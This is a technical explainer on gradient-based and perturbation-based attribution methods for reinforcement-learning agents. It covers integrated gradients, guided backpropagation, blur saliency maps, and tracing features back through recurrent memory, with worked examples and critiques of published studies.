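Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to its $i$-th input. The score for the $i$-th input is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average of $\partial_i f$ along the path.

The scores always add up to the difference between the feature's value at the input and its value at the baseline. To prove this, let $\varphi(\alpha) = f(u + \alpha(x - u))$, the feature's value at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

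$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)\, \partial_i f\big(u + \alpha(x - u)\big)$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = f(x) - f(u)$$

A ReLU network's gradient jumps at kinks, but the function itself is continuous, and the line normally crosses only finitely many kinks. The same argument therefore holds for each segment between kinks, and adding the results for the segments gives the result for the whole line.

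For the two-cue feature with baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the feature equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so the coin and the wall each score 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which matches $f(1, 1) - f(0, 0)$.

| Calculation | Coin | Wall | Question it answers |
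|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | How fast does the feature change if this input changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | How much would the feature lose if this input went to zero and the gradient stayed constant? |
| Removing one input from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Does the feature need this input when the other is present? |
| Adding one input to (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | Is this input enough without the other? |
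| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this input along the straight line? |

Removing the coin would leave the feature at 1, even though the coin's score is 0.5. A larger score also doesn't mean that an input is more necessary. If the wall counted three times as much, the feature would be $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - 3x_2)$. The ReLU would switch off a quarter of the way along the line, giving the coin 0.25 and the wall 0.75, but either object alone would still bring the feature to 1.

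The split also depends on the path. In the original example, bringing the coin fully into view before the wall would give the coin a score of 1 and the wall 0, and reversing the order would reverse the scores. The total is the same either way. The straight line is a convention that treats the inputs alike, but it passes through images in which everything is partly faded in. The game never displays such images, and a network may behave oddly on them.

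### Choosing a baseline

With $(0, 1)$ as the baseline, the wall is already in view. The feature equals 1 all along the line, so both scores are 0. These scores are as valid as the earlier ones, but they apply to a different comparison.

*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), which applies the method to models for robots, calls the baseline a null input and chooses it so that the model's output is about zero. The scores then add up to roughly the whole output. For images, the baseline is usually a black frame, but this again gives a black velocity square a score of zero, because the square has the same value in the input and the baseline and so $x_i - u_i$ is zero. Mid-grey should represent no horizontal speed in CoinRun, so it would be a more sensible baseline for the square.

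In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With ten points at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$, the gradient of the two-cue feature is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the rest. These include 0.5, where the ReLU's input is exactly 0 and software usually takes its slope to be 0. Each object then scores 0.4, so the total is 0.8 when it should be 1. Using the midpoints 0.05, 0.15, and so on happens to give the exact answer. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(u)$ can reveal such errors, and using more points usually reduces them.

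### Rules that alter the backward pass

Plain gradient maps of large networks often look like scattered dots. Some methods try to produce cleaner maps by changing the rules of backpropagation.

At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation stops the signal if the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also stops it if the signal arriving from the layer above is negative, on the reasoning that the analyst wants to see what the unit detects. In the small network, the value falls as $u_1$ rises, so the signal reaching $u_1$ is $-0.4$. Guided backpropagation stops it there, and the buzzsaw pixel gets a score of 0 although its gradient is $-0.8$. If the analyst starts from $u_1$ itself, the signal is positive and the scores are 2 and $-1$, the same as the ordinary gradient. The method can therefore show what drives a buzzsaw feature but omit the buzzsaw from a map of the value.

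Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the size of the output and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. In its basic form, the relevance $R_i$ of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ in the layer above. Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In a ReLU network with no constant terms, this form gives the same scores as gradient times input. Other versions use different rules for dividing the relevance.

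Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation don't generally return a derivative of the chosen quantity, so their scores may not predict how even a tiny change to the image would affect that quantity. Randomization tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether the attribution map changes, raised further doubts about guided backpropagation in image classifiers.

### From pixels to a feature

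*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied the plain gradient to single neurons. Its agents learned to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Each agent sees the game from its own position on an 84 by 84 pixel screen that also displays the status of the flags.

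To find neurons worth examining, they recorded 100 episodes and looked for the single neuron in the hidden state that best predicted each fact about the game. The prediction used one threshold on the neuron's activation, with the fact counted as true on one side and false on the other. They called a neuron distinctly selective if this rule was right in more than 97% of timesteps, and their main agent had four such neurons. That standard is demanding for common situations but not for rare ones, since a rule that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time about something that happens 3% of the time.

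For each pixel, they then added up the absolute gradients of the value, the policy or one of the four neurons. One of these neurons encodes whether an opponent is holding the flag. In the sequence they published, its map highlights the opposing flag carrier at time $t$ and both opponents at $t + 2$. By $t + 4$, the carrier has been taken out of play, the flag is back at its base, and the map highlights the on-screen information instead.

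This supports the neuron's label, because the highlighted regions contain the relevant information at each moment. But the evidence comes from one selected sequence, and absolute values hide the direction of each effect. At $t + 4$, no opponent has the flag, so the bright screen display could be keeping the neuron's activity low, or changing the display could be the quickest way to raise its activity. The agent is also recurrent, and a gradient with respect to the current frame can't show how much of the neuron's activity comes from earlier frames.

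In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) built the feature into the agent instead of searching for it. Their agent, RS-Rainbow, adds an attention module to Rainbow, a network that estimates the value of each action. Rainbow's convolutional layers reduce four game frames to a 7 by 7 grid, and the module scores the importance of each position. The network converts these scores into weights and multiplies the activations by them, so positions with high scores have more influence on later layers. In the published examples, the module produces two sets of scores.

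For each set, Yang and colleagues took the largest score and differentiated it with respect to the input frames:

$$G_n = \frac{\partial \max_l A_{n,l}}{\partial S}$$

Here $A_{n,l}$ is the score at position $l$ in set $n$, and $S$ is the stack of frames. The paper calls the region with nonzero gradients a gaze. In the racing game Enduro, one gaze followed the player's car and the other usually covered cars further up the road. Once the agent had passed enough cars for the day, it stopped driving, and both gazes moved to the panel showing the victory flags. Just before the next day began, the agent started to accelerate, and one gaze moved to the mountains and the sky at dawn. In smog, the same gaze moved to empty fields, and the agent sometimes hit other cars.

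These maps are less detailed than they appear. Yang and colleagues marked every pixel with a nonzero gradient, and such pixels can only lie in the patch that feeds the highest-scoring of the 49 positions. Judging by the filter sizes, the patch is 36 by 36 pixels, or about 18% of an 84 by 84 frame. The mask therefore shows little more than which position scored highest. They acknowledged that it covers a large area and can't pinpoint individual objects.

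They also draw strong conclusions from the gazes, for example that the agent stops driving because it recognises the flags as a sign that no more reward is available. The gradient shows that pixels in that region affect an importance score, but not that the agent would keep driving if someone covered the flags.

### From a feature to the value

Measuring a feature's effect on an output is a separate calculation from making a pixel map, and the two results can differ sharply. Suppose the two-cue feature adds $0.1 f$ to an agent's value estimate. At $(1, 1)$, the gradient of the value with respect to the feature is 0.1, and integrated gradients from $f = 0$ gives the feature a score of 0.1. The gradient of the value with respect to the coin is $0.1 \times 0 = 0$, so the pixel map is blank even though the feature contributes to the value.

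The designers of the 2020 CoinRun agent applied integrated gradients to layer 2b in this way. They split the value function into two parts, $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The first part, $A$, computes the layer's activations from the observation $x$, and the second, $F$, computes the value from those activations. The attributions are

$$\left( \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big) \, d\alpha \right) \odot A(x)$$

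where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. They approximated the integral with ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. The result has one score for every channel at every position, and the scores add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, apart from the error in the approximation.

The baseline is a layer with every activation set to zero. The designers found that $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value estimate. A positive score therefore means better than a fairly ordinary situation, and a negative score means worse. If the baseline represented certain failure instead, the same coin and buzzsaw could get quite different scores.

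The scores were very concentrated. The designers reduced the channels to four NMF directions, which gave about 4,000 combinations of position and direction on the 32 by 32 grid. In a frame they picked as an example, the ten largest scores made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The designers suggested that the network may identify objects from a few small arrangements of pixels. In the finished interface, they spread each score over neighbouring positions so that the size of a coloured area would reflect the score's strength, which made locations somewhat less precise.

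They used this interface to investigate errors in the value estimate. To find them, they searched for timesteps where an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had expected. Such a surprise can mean that something unusual happened in the game or that the estimate was wrong. Two of the frames they found contained what they called hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there:

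- In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network mistook it for a coin.
- In the other, described earlier, the network mistook the figure for a buzzsaw and the estimate fell by nine percentage points. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the attribution at the figure was larger.

The second case shows why position matters. An analyst who knew only that the buzzsaw feature had lowered the value would probably have attributed the drop to the presence of a real buzzsaw. The map pointed to the figure instead, although most features in this frame had an unexplained mixture of positive and negative scores.

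Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did. The attributions also cover only the step from the feature to the value. A position in layer 2b corresponds to a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, and the designers looked at the patch and judged that the yellow-brown curve resembled a coin. Differentiating the coin feature with respect to the pixels would help check this judgement, and repainting the curve in another colour would test it directly.

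### Blurring as an alternative

According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Wang and colleagues brought gradient-based saliency maps to deep reinforcement learning in 2016. They computed the Jacobian, the gradient of every output with respect to every input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues considered these maps generally poor and proposed a replacement.

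"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" objects that a gradient describes changes with no physical meaning. For example, a gradient can point towards brightening one pixel, darkening its neighbour and tinting a third, which produces an image unlike anything in the game. The paper instead examines what happens when the agent is less certain about what is at a particular place, such as the location of the ball in Pong.

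To find out, they blurred a small region of the current frame and measured how much the output changed. For a frame $I$ and a location $(i, j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

where $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at $(i, j)$ and fades towards 0 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the blurred copy replaces the original only near that location. The score for the policy is half the squared distance between the logits before and after:

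$$S_\pi(i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I, i, j)) \right\rVert^2$$

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" measures how much blurring part of a frame affects the critic by taking the squared change in the value. An analyst could replace the value with a hidden feature $z$ in the same formula. The paper scores every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame requires 256 blurred images, each with its own forward pass. A gradient needs only one backward pass.

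The two methods are closely related because a slight blur changes a feature by approximately $\nabla z \cdot (\Phi - I)$, the sum of the pixel gradients weighted by how much the blur alters each pixel. Gradients of opposite sign at neighbouring pixels can look like noise on a gradient map but largely cancel in this sum. Greydanus and colleagues suggested that restricting the change to a meaningful direction makes their maps easier to interpret.

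Blurring has no effect on an area of uniform colour, so it would not reveal that a network uses the shade of a wide, even sky. Redundant cues are a problem here too, because blurring either the coin or the wall while the other is in view leaves the two-cue feature at 1. Squaring the change also removes its sign.

As the ball approached Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They explained that the ball moves predictably, so the agent doesn't need to check it in every frame. But the agent has a recurrent memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so the ball's earlier positions could still have been affecting the agent's choices without appearing on the map.

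The paper's published comparison of the gradient and blur methods shows a single frame of Breakout. The code, in a notebook by Greydanus (2017) with the same title as the paper, draws the squared gradient at every pixel without smoothing, but stretches the widely spaced blur scores to fill the frame, which makes them look smoother. It also sets the brightness of each map by hand. For the actor, it multiplies each logit's gradient by the logit and sums the results, which gives the gradient of half the sum of the squared logits. The blur score measures changes in the logits, so the two actor maps don't measure quite the same thing. The picture fairly illustrates the complaint that gradients are noisy, but it is weak evidence that blurring identifies the right pixels more reliably.

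### Comparisons between methods

Rosynski and colleagues compared several gradient methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They agreed that plain gradients were too noisy to be very useful. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest maps, and its highlights persisted over most frames of a video. They disputed the claim that guided backpropagation merely traces edges, at least for reinforcement-learning agents, but they judged the maps by eye.

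They also tested Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by the average gradient of an output over the channel's positions, adds up the weighted activations and discards negative totals. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM didn't highlight the oxygen bar or the divers the agent had collected, while guided backpropagation highlighted both. The maps also had no visible connection to the chosen action. When the agent moved towards or away from a fish, Grad-CAM didn't single out that fish.

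The maps were still useful for finding programming errors. One agent was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, which seemed good enough, but the gradients in the part of the network that estimates a situation's value were strong and chaotic. Rosynski and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in how they had connected the layers. Finding such errors only requires a map to look abnormal when the network is built incorrectly, which is a much lower standard than identifying the cause of a decision.

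Later studies replaced visual judgement with numerical tests. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) presents, to its authors' knowledge, the first numerical comparison of saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning agents. It covers methods that alter the image, and tunes each method's settings first because the maps depend on those settings.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested saliency maps in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* by keeping the highlighted pixels, replacing the rest with background, and checking whether the agent still chose the same action. With the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, it did so in 16.9% of cases in Super Mario Bros, 27.4% in Enduro and 92.7% in a driving simulator. With VisionMask, a network they had trained to produce masks, the figures were 95.9%, 98.7% and 98.1%.

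This comparison favours VisionMask because its training rewards masks that preserve the agent's action. A mask can also pass the test by keeping nearly everything. RISE, a method that tries random masks, preserved the action in 80.5% to 92.6% of cases across the six games, although its scores were spread almost evenly over the image. Zuo and colleagues therefore added pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the probability of the original action rose. On this second test, where higher is better, VisionMask scored 67.6 in Super Mario Bros and the blur maps scored 20.2. In the driving simulator, the scores were almost equal, at 25.8 and 24.7.

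The choice of replacement pixels matters here, as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients. When Zuo and colleagues replaced pixels with black instead of background in Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's score on the second test fell from 67.5 to 51.7. They didn't test a gradient method, so their results don't show whether gradients or blurring is more faithful to what the network computes.

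Such tests also lack an independent record of which pixels the agent used. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer only once, with agents whose images contained hint pixels they had added. It proposes using a differentiable version of the Atari console as a test case, because every step of the console's computation is known.

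## Tracing a feature back through the agent's memory

The maps in the previous section treat the agent's previous hidden state as a constant, so they leave out anything a recurrent agent carries over from earlier frames. If its buzzsaw feature stays high while an enemy blocks the buzzsaw from view, the pixels responsible are in an earlier frame. To find them, the analyst has to follow the gradient back through the hidden state.

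### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent agent computes each hidden state from the one before it and the new observation, $h_s = f(h_{s-1}, o_s)$. Two matrices of derivatives, or Jacobians, describe how a small change passes through this update:

$$J_s = \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}, \qquad B_s = \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial o_s}$$

Suppose the observation at step $t-k$ changes by a small amount $\delta$ and all other observations stay the same. The hidden state at that step changes by $B_{t-k}\,\delta$. One step later the change is $J_{t-k+1} B_{t-k}\,\delta$, and each further step multiplies it by another $J$. At step $t$, the feature $z_t = v \cdot h_t$ reads off the part of the change that lies along $v$. Therefore

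$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial o_{t-k}} = v^\top J_t \, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t-k+1} \, B_{t-k}$$

The product contains $k$ hidden-state Jacobians. For $k = 0$ it contains none, and the formula gives the map for the current observation.

In practice, a computer multiplies from the left, starting with $v^\top$ and multiplying by $J_t$, then $J_{t-1}$, and so on. The vector at each stage is the gradient of the feature with respect to an earlier hidden state, and multiplying it by that step's $B$ gives a saliency map for that step's frame. A single backward pass therefore gives a map for every earlier frame.

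Tracing a feature back through the agent's memory uses backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent networks. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) describes it as unrolling the network through the sequence and treating the result as one large network with shared weights. Training code often stops the unrolling after a fixed number of steps to save computation. An analyst who reuses that code will get a gradient of exactly zero for inputs from before that cutoff, even if the agent still remembers them.

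Two details of an agent's design affect the calculation. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state and the hidden state, so $h_s$ in the formula has to include both. Some agents also receive their own previous action as an input, and Schlegel and colleagues compare several ways of feeding it in. A map over observations omits these actions, so they need separate scores.

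### How quickly influence fades

The simplest possible memory is a single number that decays and takes in new input:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + w\,o_t$$

Here every $J$ equals $a$ and every $B$ equals $w$, so the gradient of $h_t$ with respect to the observation $k$ steps earlier is $w\,a^k$. The table gives the factor $a^k$.

| $a$ | 1 step back | 5 steps back | 20 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
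| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |

With $a = 0.5$, the gradient for a frame 20 steps back is almost zero, which accurately reflects how little of that frame remains in the agent's memory. Because the network is linear, even replacing the frame completely would change $h_t$ by only about a millionth as much as the same replacement in the current frame.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, work out the same case for a vector of memory units. The number $a$ becomes a matrix $A$, and the gradient contains $A^k$, so different directions in the hidden state can fade at different rates. Suppose one unit has a decay factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5, and a feature adds the fast-fading unit to 0.01 times the slow-fading one. If both units receive the same input, the fast-fading unit accounts for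 nearly all of the feature's sensitivity to the current frame. For a frame 20 steps back, the slow-fading unit contributes over 1,000 times as much as the fast-fading one. An agent therefore has no single memory span, because two features in the same hidden state can depend on very different stretches of the past.

### A gate that hides its cue

Many recurrent networks use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information enters or stays in memory. Suppose a network sees a cue $c$ and a value $x$, and stores

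$$m = g\,x, \qquad g = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(20(c - 0.5)\big)$$

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes the rise steep, so the cue $c$ controls whether the network stores $x$. The gate is 0.99995 when $c = 1$, which stores almost all of $x$, and 0.00005 when $c = 0$, which stores almost none of it.

The derivative of the gate with respect to the cue is $20\,g(1-g)$. At $c = 1$ this is about 0.0009, because the gate is almost fully open and would stay that way if the cue were slightly weaker. If $x = 1$, the gradient of the memory is about 1 with respect to the value and 0.0009 with respect to the cue. A saliency map would show the value about 1,100 times as strongly as the cue, although removing either would empty the memory.

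The gradient with respect to the cue stays at 0.0009 whether the network keeps $m$ unchanged for 20 steps or 200, so the passage of time does not cause the small value. Schlegel and colleagues call the underlying condition saturation, in which a unit's activation sits at the extreme of its range.

Integrated gradients can recover the cue, but the scores depend on the baseline. Moving $c$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 gives the cue a score of almost 1. If the baseline sets both to 0, the cue and the value each score about 0.5. A more direct check is to replay the episode without the cue and see whether the memory changes. This also distinguishes a saturated gate from real forgetting, both of which can produce a near-zero gradient.

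### Vanishing saliency in trained networks

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether gradients can find important inputs early in a sequence. They worked with classifiers instead of agents, but many recurrent agents use the same LSTM design. Its cell state $m_t$ and hidden state $h_t$ follow

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot n_t, \qquad h_t = q_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

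where $f_t$, $i_t$ and $q_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $n_t$ is the new content on offer. Ismail and colleagues argue that the terms of the gradient that pass through the recurrent weights often die out over many steps. What remains depends on the forget gate, so saliency shrinks as the gate repeatedly removes part of the memory.

Their approximation also multiplies the gradient by a factor from the output gate and the tanh at every step, which exaggerates how much it shrinks. Along the direct path through the cell state, each step multiplies the gradient only by $f_t$, and the output factor applies once, at the end. A unit whose forget gate stays at 0.99 would still pass on about 37% of the gradient after 100 steps.

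They generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 numbers per step. In one block of each sequence, they added 1 to every number for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the block revealed the class. They then scored the overlap between the saliency map and the input from 0 to 1. Because the score also includes the noise outside the block, even a map that marked the block perfectly would score well below 1. The table compares an ordinary LSTM with the modified version they proposed.

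| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy (%) | LSTM overlap | Modified accuracy (%) | Modified overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.110 |

The middle row matters most. The LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it must have used the early block, but the overlap was zero to three decimal places. The first row is much weaker evidence because its accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing, and a network that has learned almost nothing from the early block should have a blank map there.

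In the modified network, a small attention module combines all the inputs so far and passes the result to the LSTM at each step. This gives the gradient a direct route from the last step to any earlier input. The module helps someone designing a network to have readable attribution maps, but an analyst can't add it to a finished agent without retraining, and the retrained agent may store different information in its memory.

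### Dividing a feature between observation and memory

An analyst may want to know how much of a feature's present value comes from the current observation and how much from memory. For a linear update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B o_t + b$, the answer is straightforward:

$$z_t = \underbrace{v \cdot A h_{t-1}}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{v \cdot B o_t}_{\text{observation}} + \underbrace{v \cdot b}_{\text{constant}}$$

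In the one-number memory with $a = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, if $h_{t-1} = 2$ and $o_t = 0.3$, then 1.8 of the total of 2.1 comes from memory and 0.3 comes from the observation.

Most recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to this sum, and the split then holds only for the function's input, not its output. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(h + o - 1)$ equals 1 when $h = 1$ and $o = 1$. It would be 0 without the memory and also 0 without the observation, so all of it could be attributed to either one. The feature $\tanh(h + o)$ is 0.999 when both inputs are 2, but removing either input lowers it by only 0.035, so the two reductions add up to much less than the feature's value.

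Some networks multiply the observation and the previous hidden state instead of adding them. If a feature is $o \times h$ with $o = 2$ and $h = 3$, no division of the 6 between the two is more correct than any other. An LSTM's cell update adds a retained term $f_t \odot m_{t-1}$ to a new term $i_t \odot n_t$, but these terms don't fully separate the influence of memory from that of the current observation. The current observation helps set the forget gate, and the previous hidden state helps set the input gate and the new content. A small retained term could mean that there was little in memory or that the current observation cleared it.

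Four forward passes are enough to test whether a split makes sense in a given case. The analyst chooses a reference hidden state $h'$ and a reference observation $o'$, and calculates

$$I = z(h, o) - z(h, o') - z(h', o) + z(h', o')$$

If $I$ is zero, the change from the reference case divides exactly into a part from memory and a part from the observation. Otherwise, $I$ is the amount that depends on the two together, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. With references of zero, $I$ is 1 for the ReLU example and about −0.93 for the tanh example.

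### Ranking directions in the hidden state

To rank features by their effect on an action's logit $y$, an analyst can repeat the projection from the first section for each unit feature direction $v_i$:

$$s_i = v_i \cdot \nabla_h y$$

Sorting the directions by the size of $s_i$ ranks them by how sensitive the logit is to each. The same calculation works for an earlier hidden state $h_{t-k}$, or with a later feature in place of the logit. The result shows which remembered features the logit or later feature is sensitive to.

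This ranking doesn't show which features contribute most to the logit's current value. Suppose the jump logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of a buzzsaw feature and by 3 for each unit of a chasm feature, and the two directions are at right angles. In the current frame, the buzzsaw feature's activation is 4 and the chasm feature's is 0.1. The chasm feature ranks first by sensitivity, but multiplying each rate by the activation gives 2.0 for the buzzsaw and 0.3 for the chasm, so the buzzsaw feature contributes more. These contributions are relative to a hidden state of zero. For principal components, subtracting the average hidden state first is often more natural, because the contributions then show how this moment differs from a typical one.

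Directions that aren't at right angles need more care. In the earlier two-neuron example, a buzzsaw of strength $b$ moves the activations by $b \times (2, 1)$, while the direction that reads off $b$ is $(2/3, -1/3)$. If the logit equals the first neuron, its gradient is $(1, 0)$. The logit rises by 2 for each unit of $b$, which is the dot product of the gradient with $(2, 1)$. Taking the dot product with the reading direction would wrongly give 2/3.

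*Saliency as causality* applies the projection to a recurrent CoinRun agent. In its example sequences, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the 20th timestep. Just before the jump, both the buzzsaw's pixels and a buzzsaw direction in the hidden state have positive scores for the jumping action. A direction's score reflects its alignment with the gradient, which measures only sensitivity, although the draft describes the score as the direction's contribution. The draft gives no figures for how consistently the pattern appears.

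### Memory at a single moment

Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, did multiply by the activation. They studied a robot that tilts a circular maze to bring a ball to the centre. A linear layer computes the scores of five actions directly from the LSTM's hidden state. The score of action $i$ is therefore the sum $\sum_j W_{ij} h_j$ over channels, and each term is exactly that channel's contribution. They set negative terms to zero and divided the rest by their total.

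In a run on the real robot, fewer than 10% of the channels supplied half of the chosen action's positive contributions at each step. Some channels contributed only while the ball was in one ring of the maze, or in a small part of it. The measure discards negative terms, so it hides channels that lower an action's score. It also credits a channel that raises all five scores equally, although this doesn't affect the choice.

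For each channel, Lee and colleagues then measured the delay between a gate opening and the channel beginning to contribute. Over 40 simulated runs, the delays were sometimes longer than 20 steps when the ball was near the centre, but 10 steps or fewer when it was further out. When they erased the network's memory at every step, it could still move the ball inwards, but it took longer to get through the last ring than through the outer ones. Both results suggest that memory matters most near the centre. Only the erasure test shows that memory affects play, however, because the delays are a correlation within each channel and don't identify which earlier frames mattered.

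The blur maps that Greydanus and colleagues made for their Atari agents cover only the current frame. To test the agents' memory, they used a milder intervention, shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but the pattern was less clear in SpaceInvaders. They acknowledged that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the encoding of the current image by the same amount would have been a useful comparison.

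For such a small change, the effect on each logit is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -0.01 \, (m \cdot \nabla_m y)$$

where $m$ is the cell state. The test therefore measures gradient times activation, added up over all of memory. If one remembered fact pushes a logit up and another pushes it down by the same amount, they cancel, and the memory looks unimportant although the agent is using both.

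Many studies of recurrent agents compute attributions only for the current image. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated animals to find food and avoid poison in a three-dimensional field. Each animal's satiety falls over time, and the animal dies if it reaches zero. They used integrated gradients to attribute the value estimate to pixels in the current image. The attribution maps highlighted several food items at once, whether or not the agents had memory.

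In a separate analysis of 100,000 frames, Sokoloski and colleagues tried to predict the value estimate from satiety and found a difference that these maps couldn't show. Satiety predicted the value estimate for recurrent agents without a direct satiety signal, but not for agents that had neither memory nor the signal. This suggests that the recurrent agents had kept track of what they had eaten. Satiety and the time until the next meal together explained only a moderate share of the recurrent agents' value estimates. Sokoloski and colleagues left for later work the question of how these agents compress past images.

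*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) deliberately stops the gradient at the present step. Its planner chooses a series of actions from one initial image and a recurrent state, which it computes from that image and the actions chosen so far. To make a map for one action, the method detaches a copy of the recurrent state from the steps that produced it, then combines gradients with the network's attention to parts of the image. The map therefore covers the image's direct influence on the action but omits its influence through the recurrent state.

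### Attribution across a whole history

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues carried the gradient all the way back, with the aim of measuring how far into the past an agent looks. Their measure, Temporal Range, starts with the size of the Jacobian $\partial y_s / \partial o_t$ for every output $y_s$ and every earlier observation $o_t$ in a window of $T$ steps. It averages these sizes over the outputs to give each observation a weight $w_t$, then takes a weighted average of the observations' ages:

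$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

They tested the measure on agents trained to repeat the observation from $k$ steps earlier, where the right answer is known. The agents used four recurrent designs: the LSTM; the GRU, a simpler gated network; and LEM and LinOSS, which are intended for long sequences. They prove that the measure equals $k$ if the agent produces only one output, at the end of the window. The values for the trained agents were very different.

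| $k$ | GRU | LEM | LSTM | LinOSS | A perfect copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.4 |

The last column gives the formula's result for an agent that copies perfectly at every step of a 32-step window, the length in their settings. It shows that much of the error comes from the measure, which counts an observation's age from the end of the window even if the observation affected only a much earlier output. An observation that the agent copies after one step can therefore count as 20 steps old. Differentiating only the final output would avoid this.

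Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested memory directly by rebuilding the hidden state at each step from only the most recent observations. With $k = 3$, the measure gave a window of 14 observations, although four contain everything the task requires. Performance with this window was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.93 with uninterrupted memory. In a noisy pole-balancing task, the window given by the measure raised performance from 0.47 to 0.95. Good performance with a short window doesn't show that older observations had no effect on the original agent, because they may have been making its performance worse.

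Transformers can avoid the long product of Jacobians because their attention layers can read stored past inputs directly. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies a transformer that chooses actions using a record of past experience in its input. The paper applies integrated gradients to the output for the best action, with a baseline that keeps the record but sets all its actions to zero. Only the action entries differ from the baseline, so all other entries score zero. The scores therefore show which remembered actions matter, but not whether the network uses the remembered places.

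*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check attributions to past frames against a known answer. The paper introduces ten games, each in two versions with the same rules. One version shows everything the agent needs on screen, and the other hides some of it. In the fully visible version, earlier frames add no information about future reward, so an ideal agent's value estimates would depend only on the current frame.

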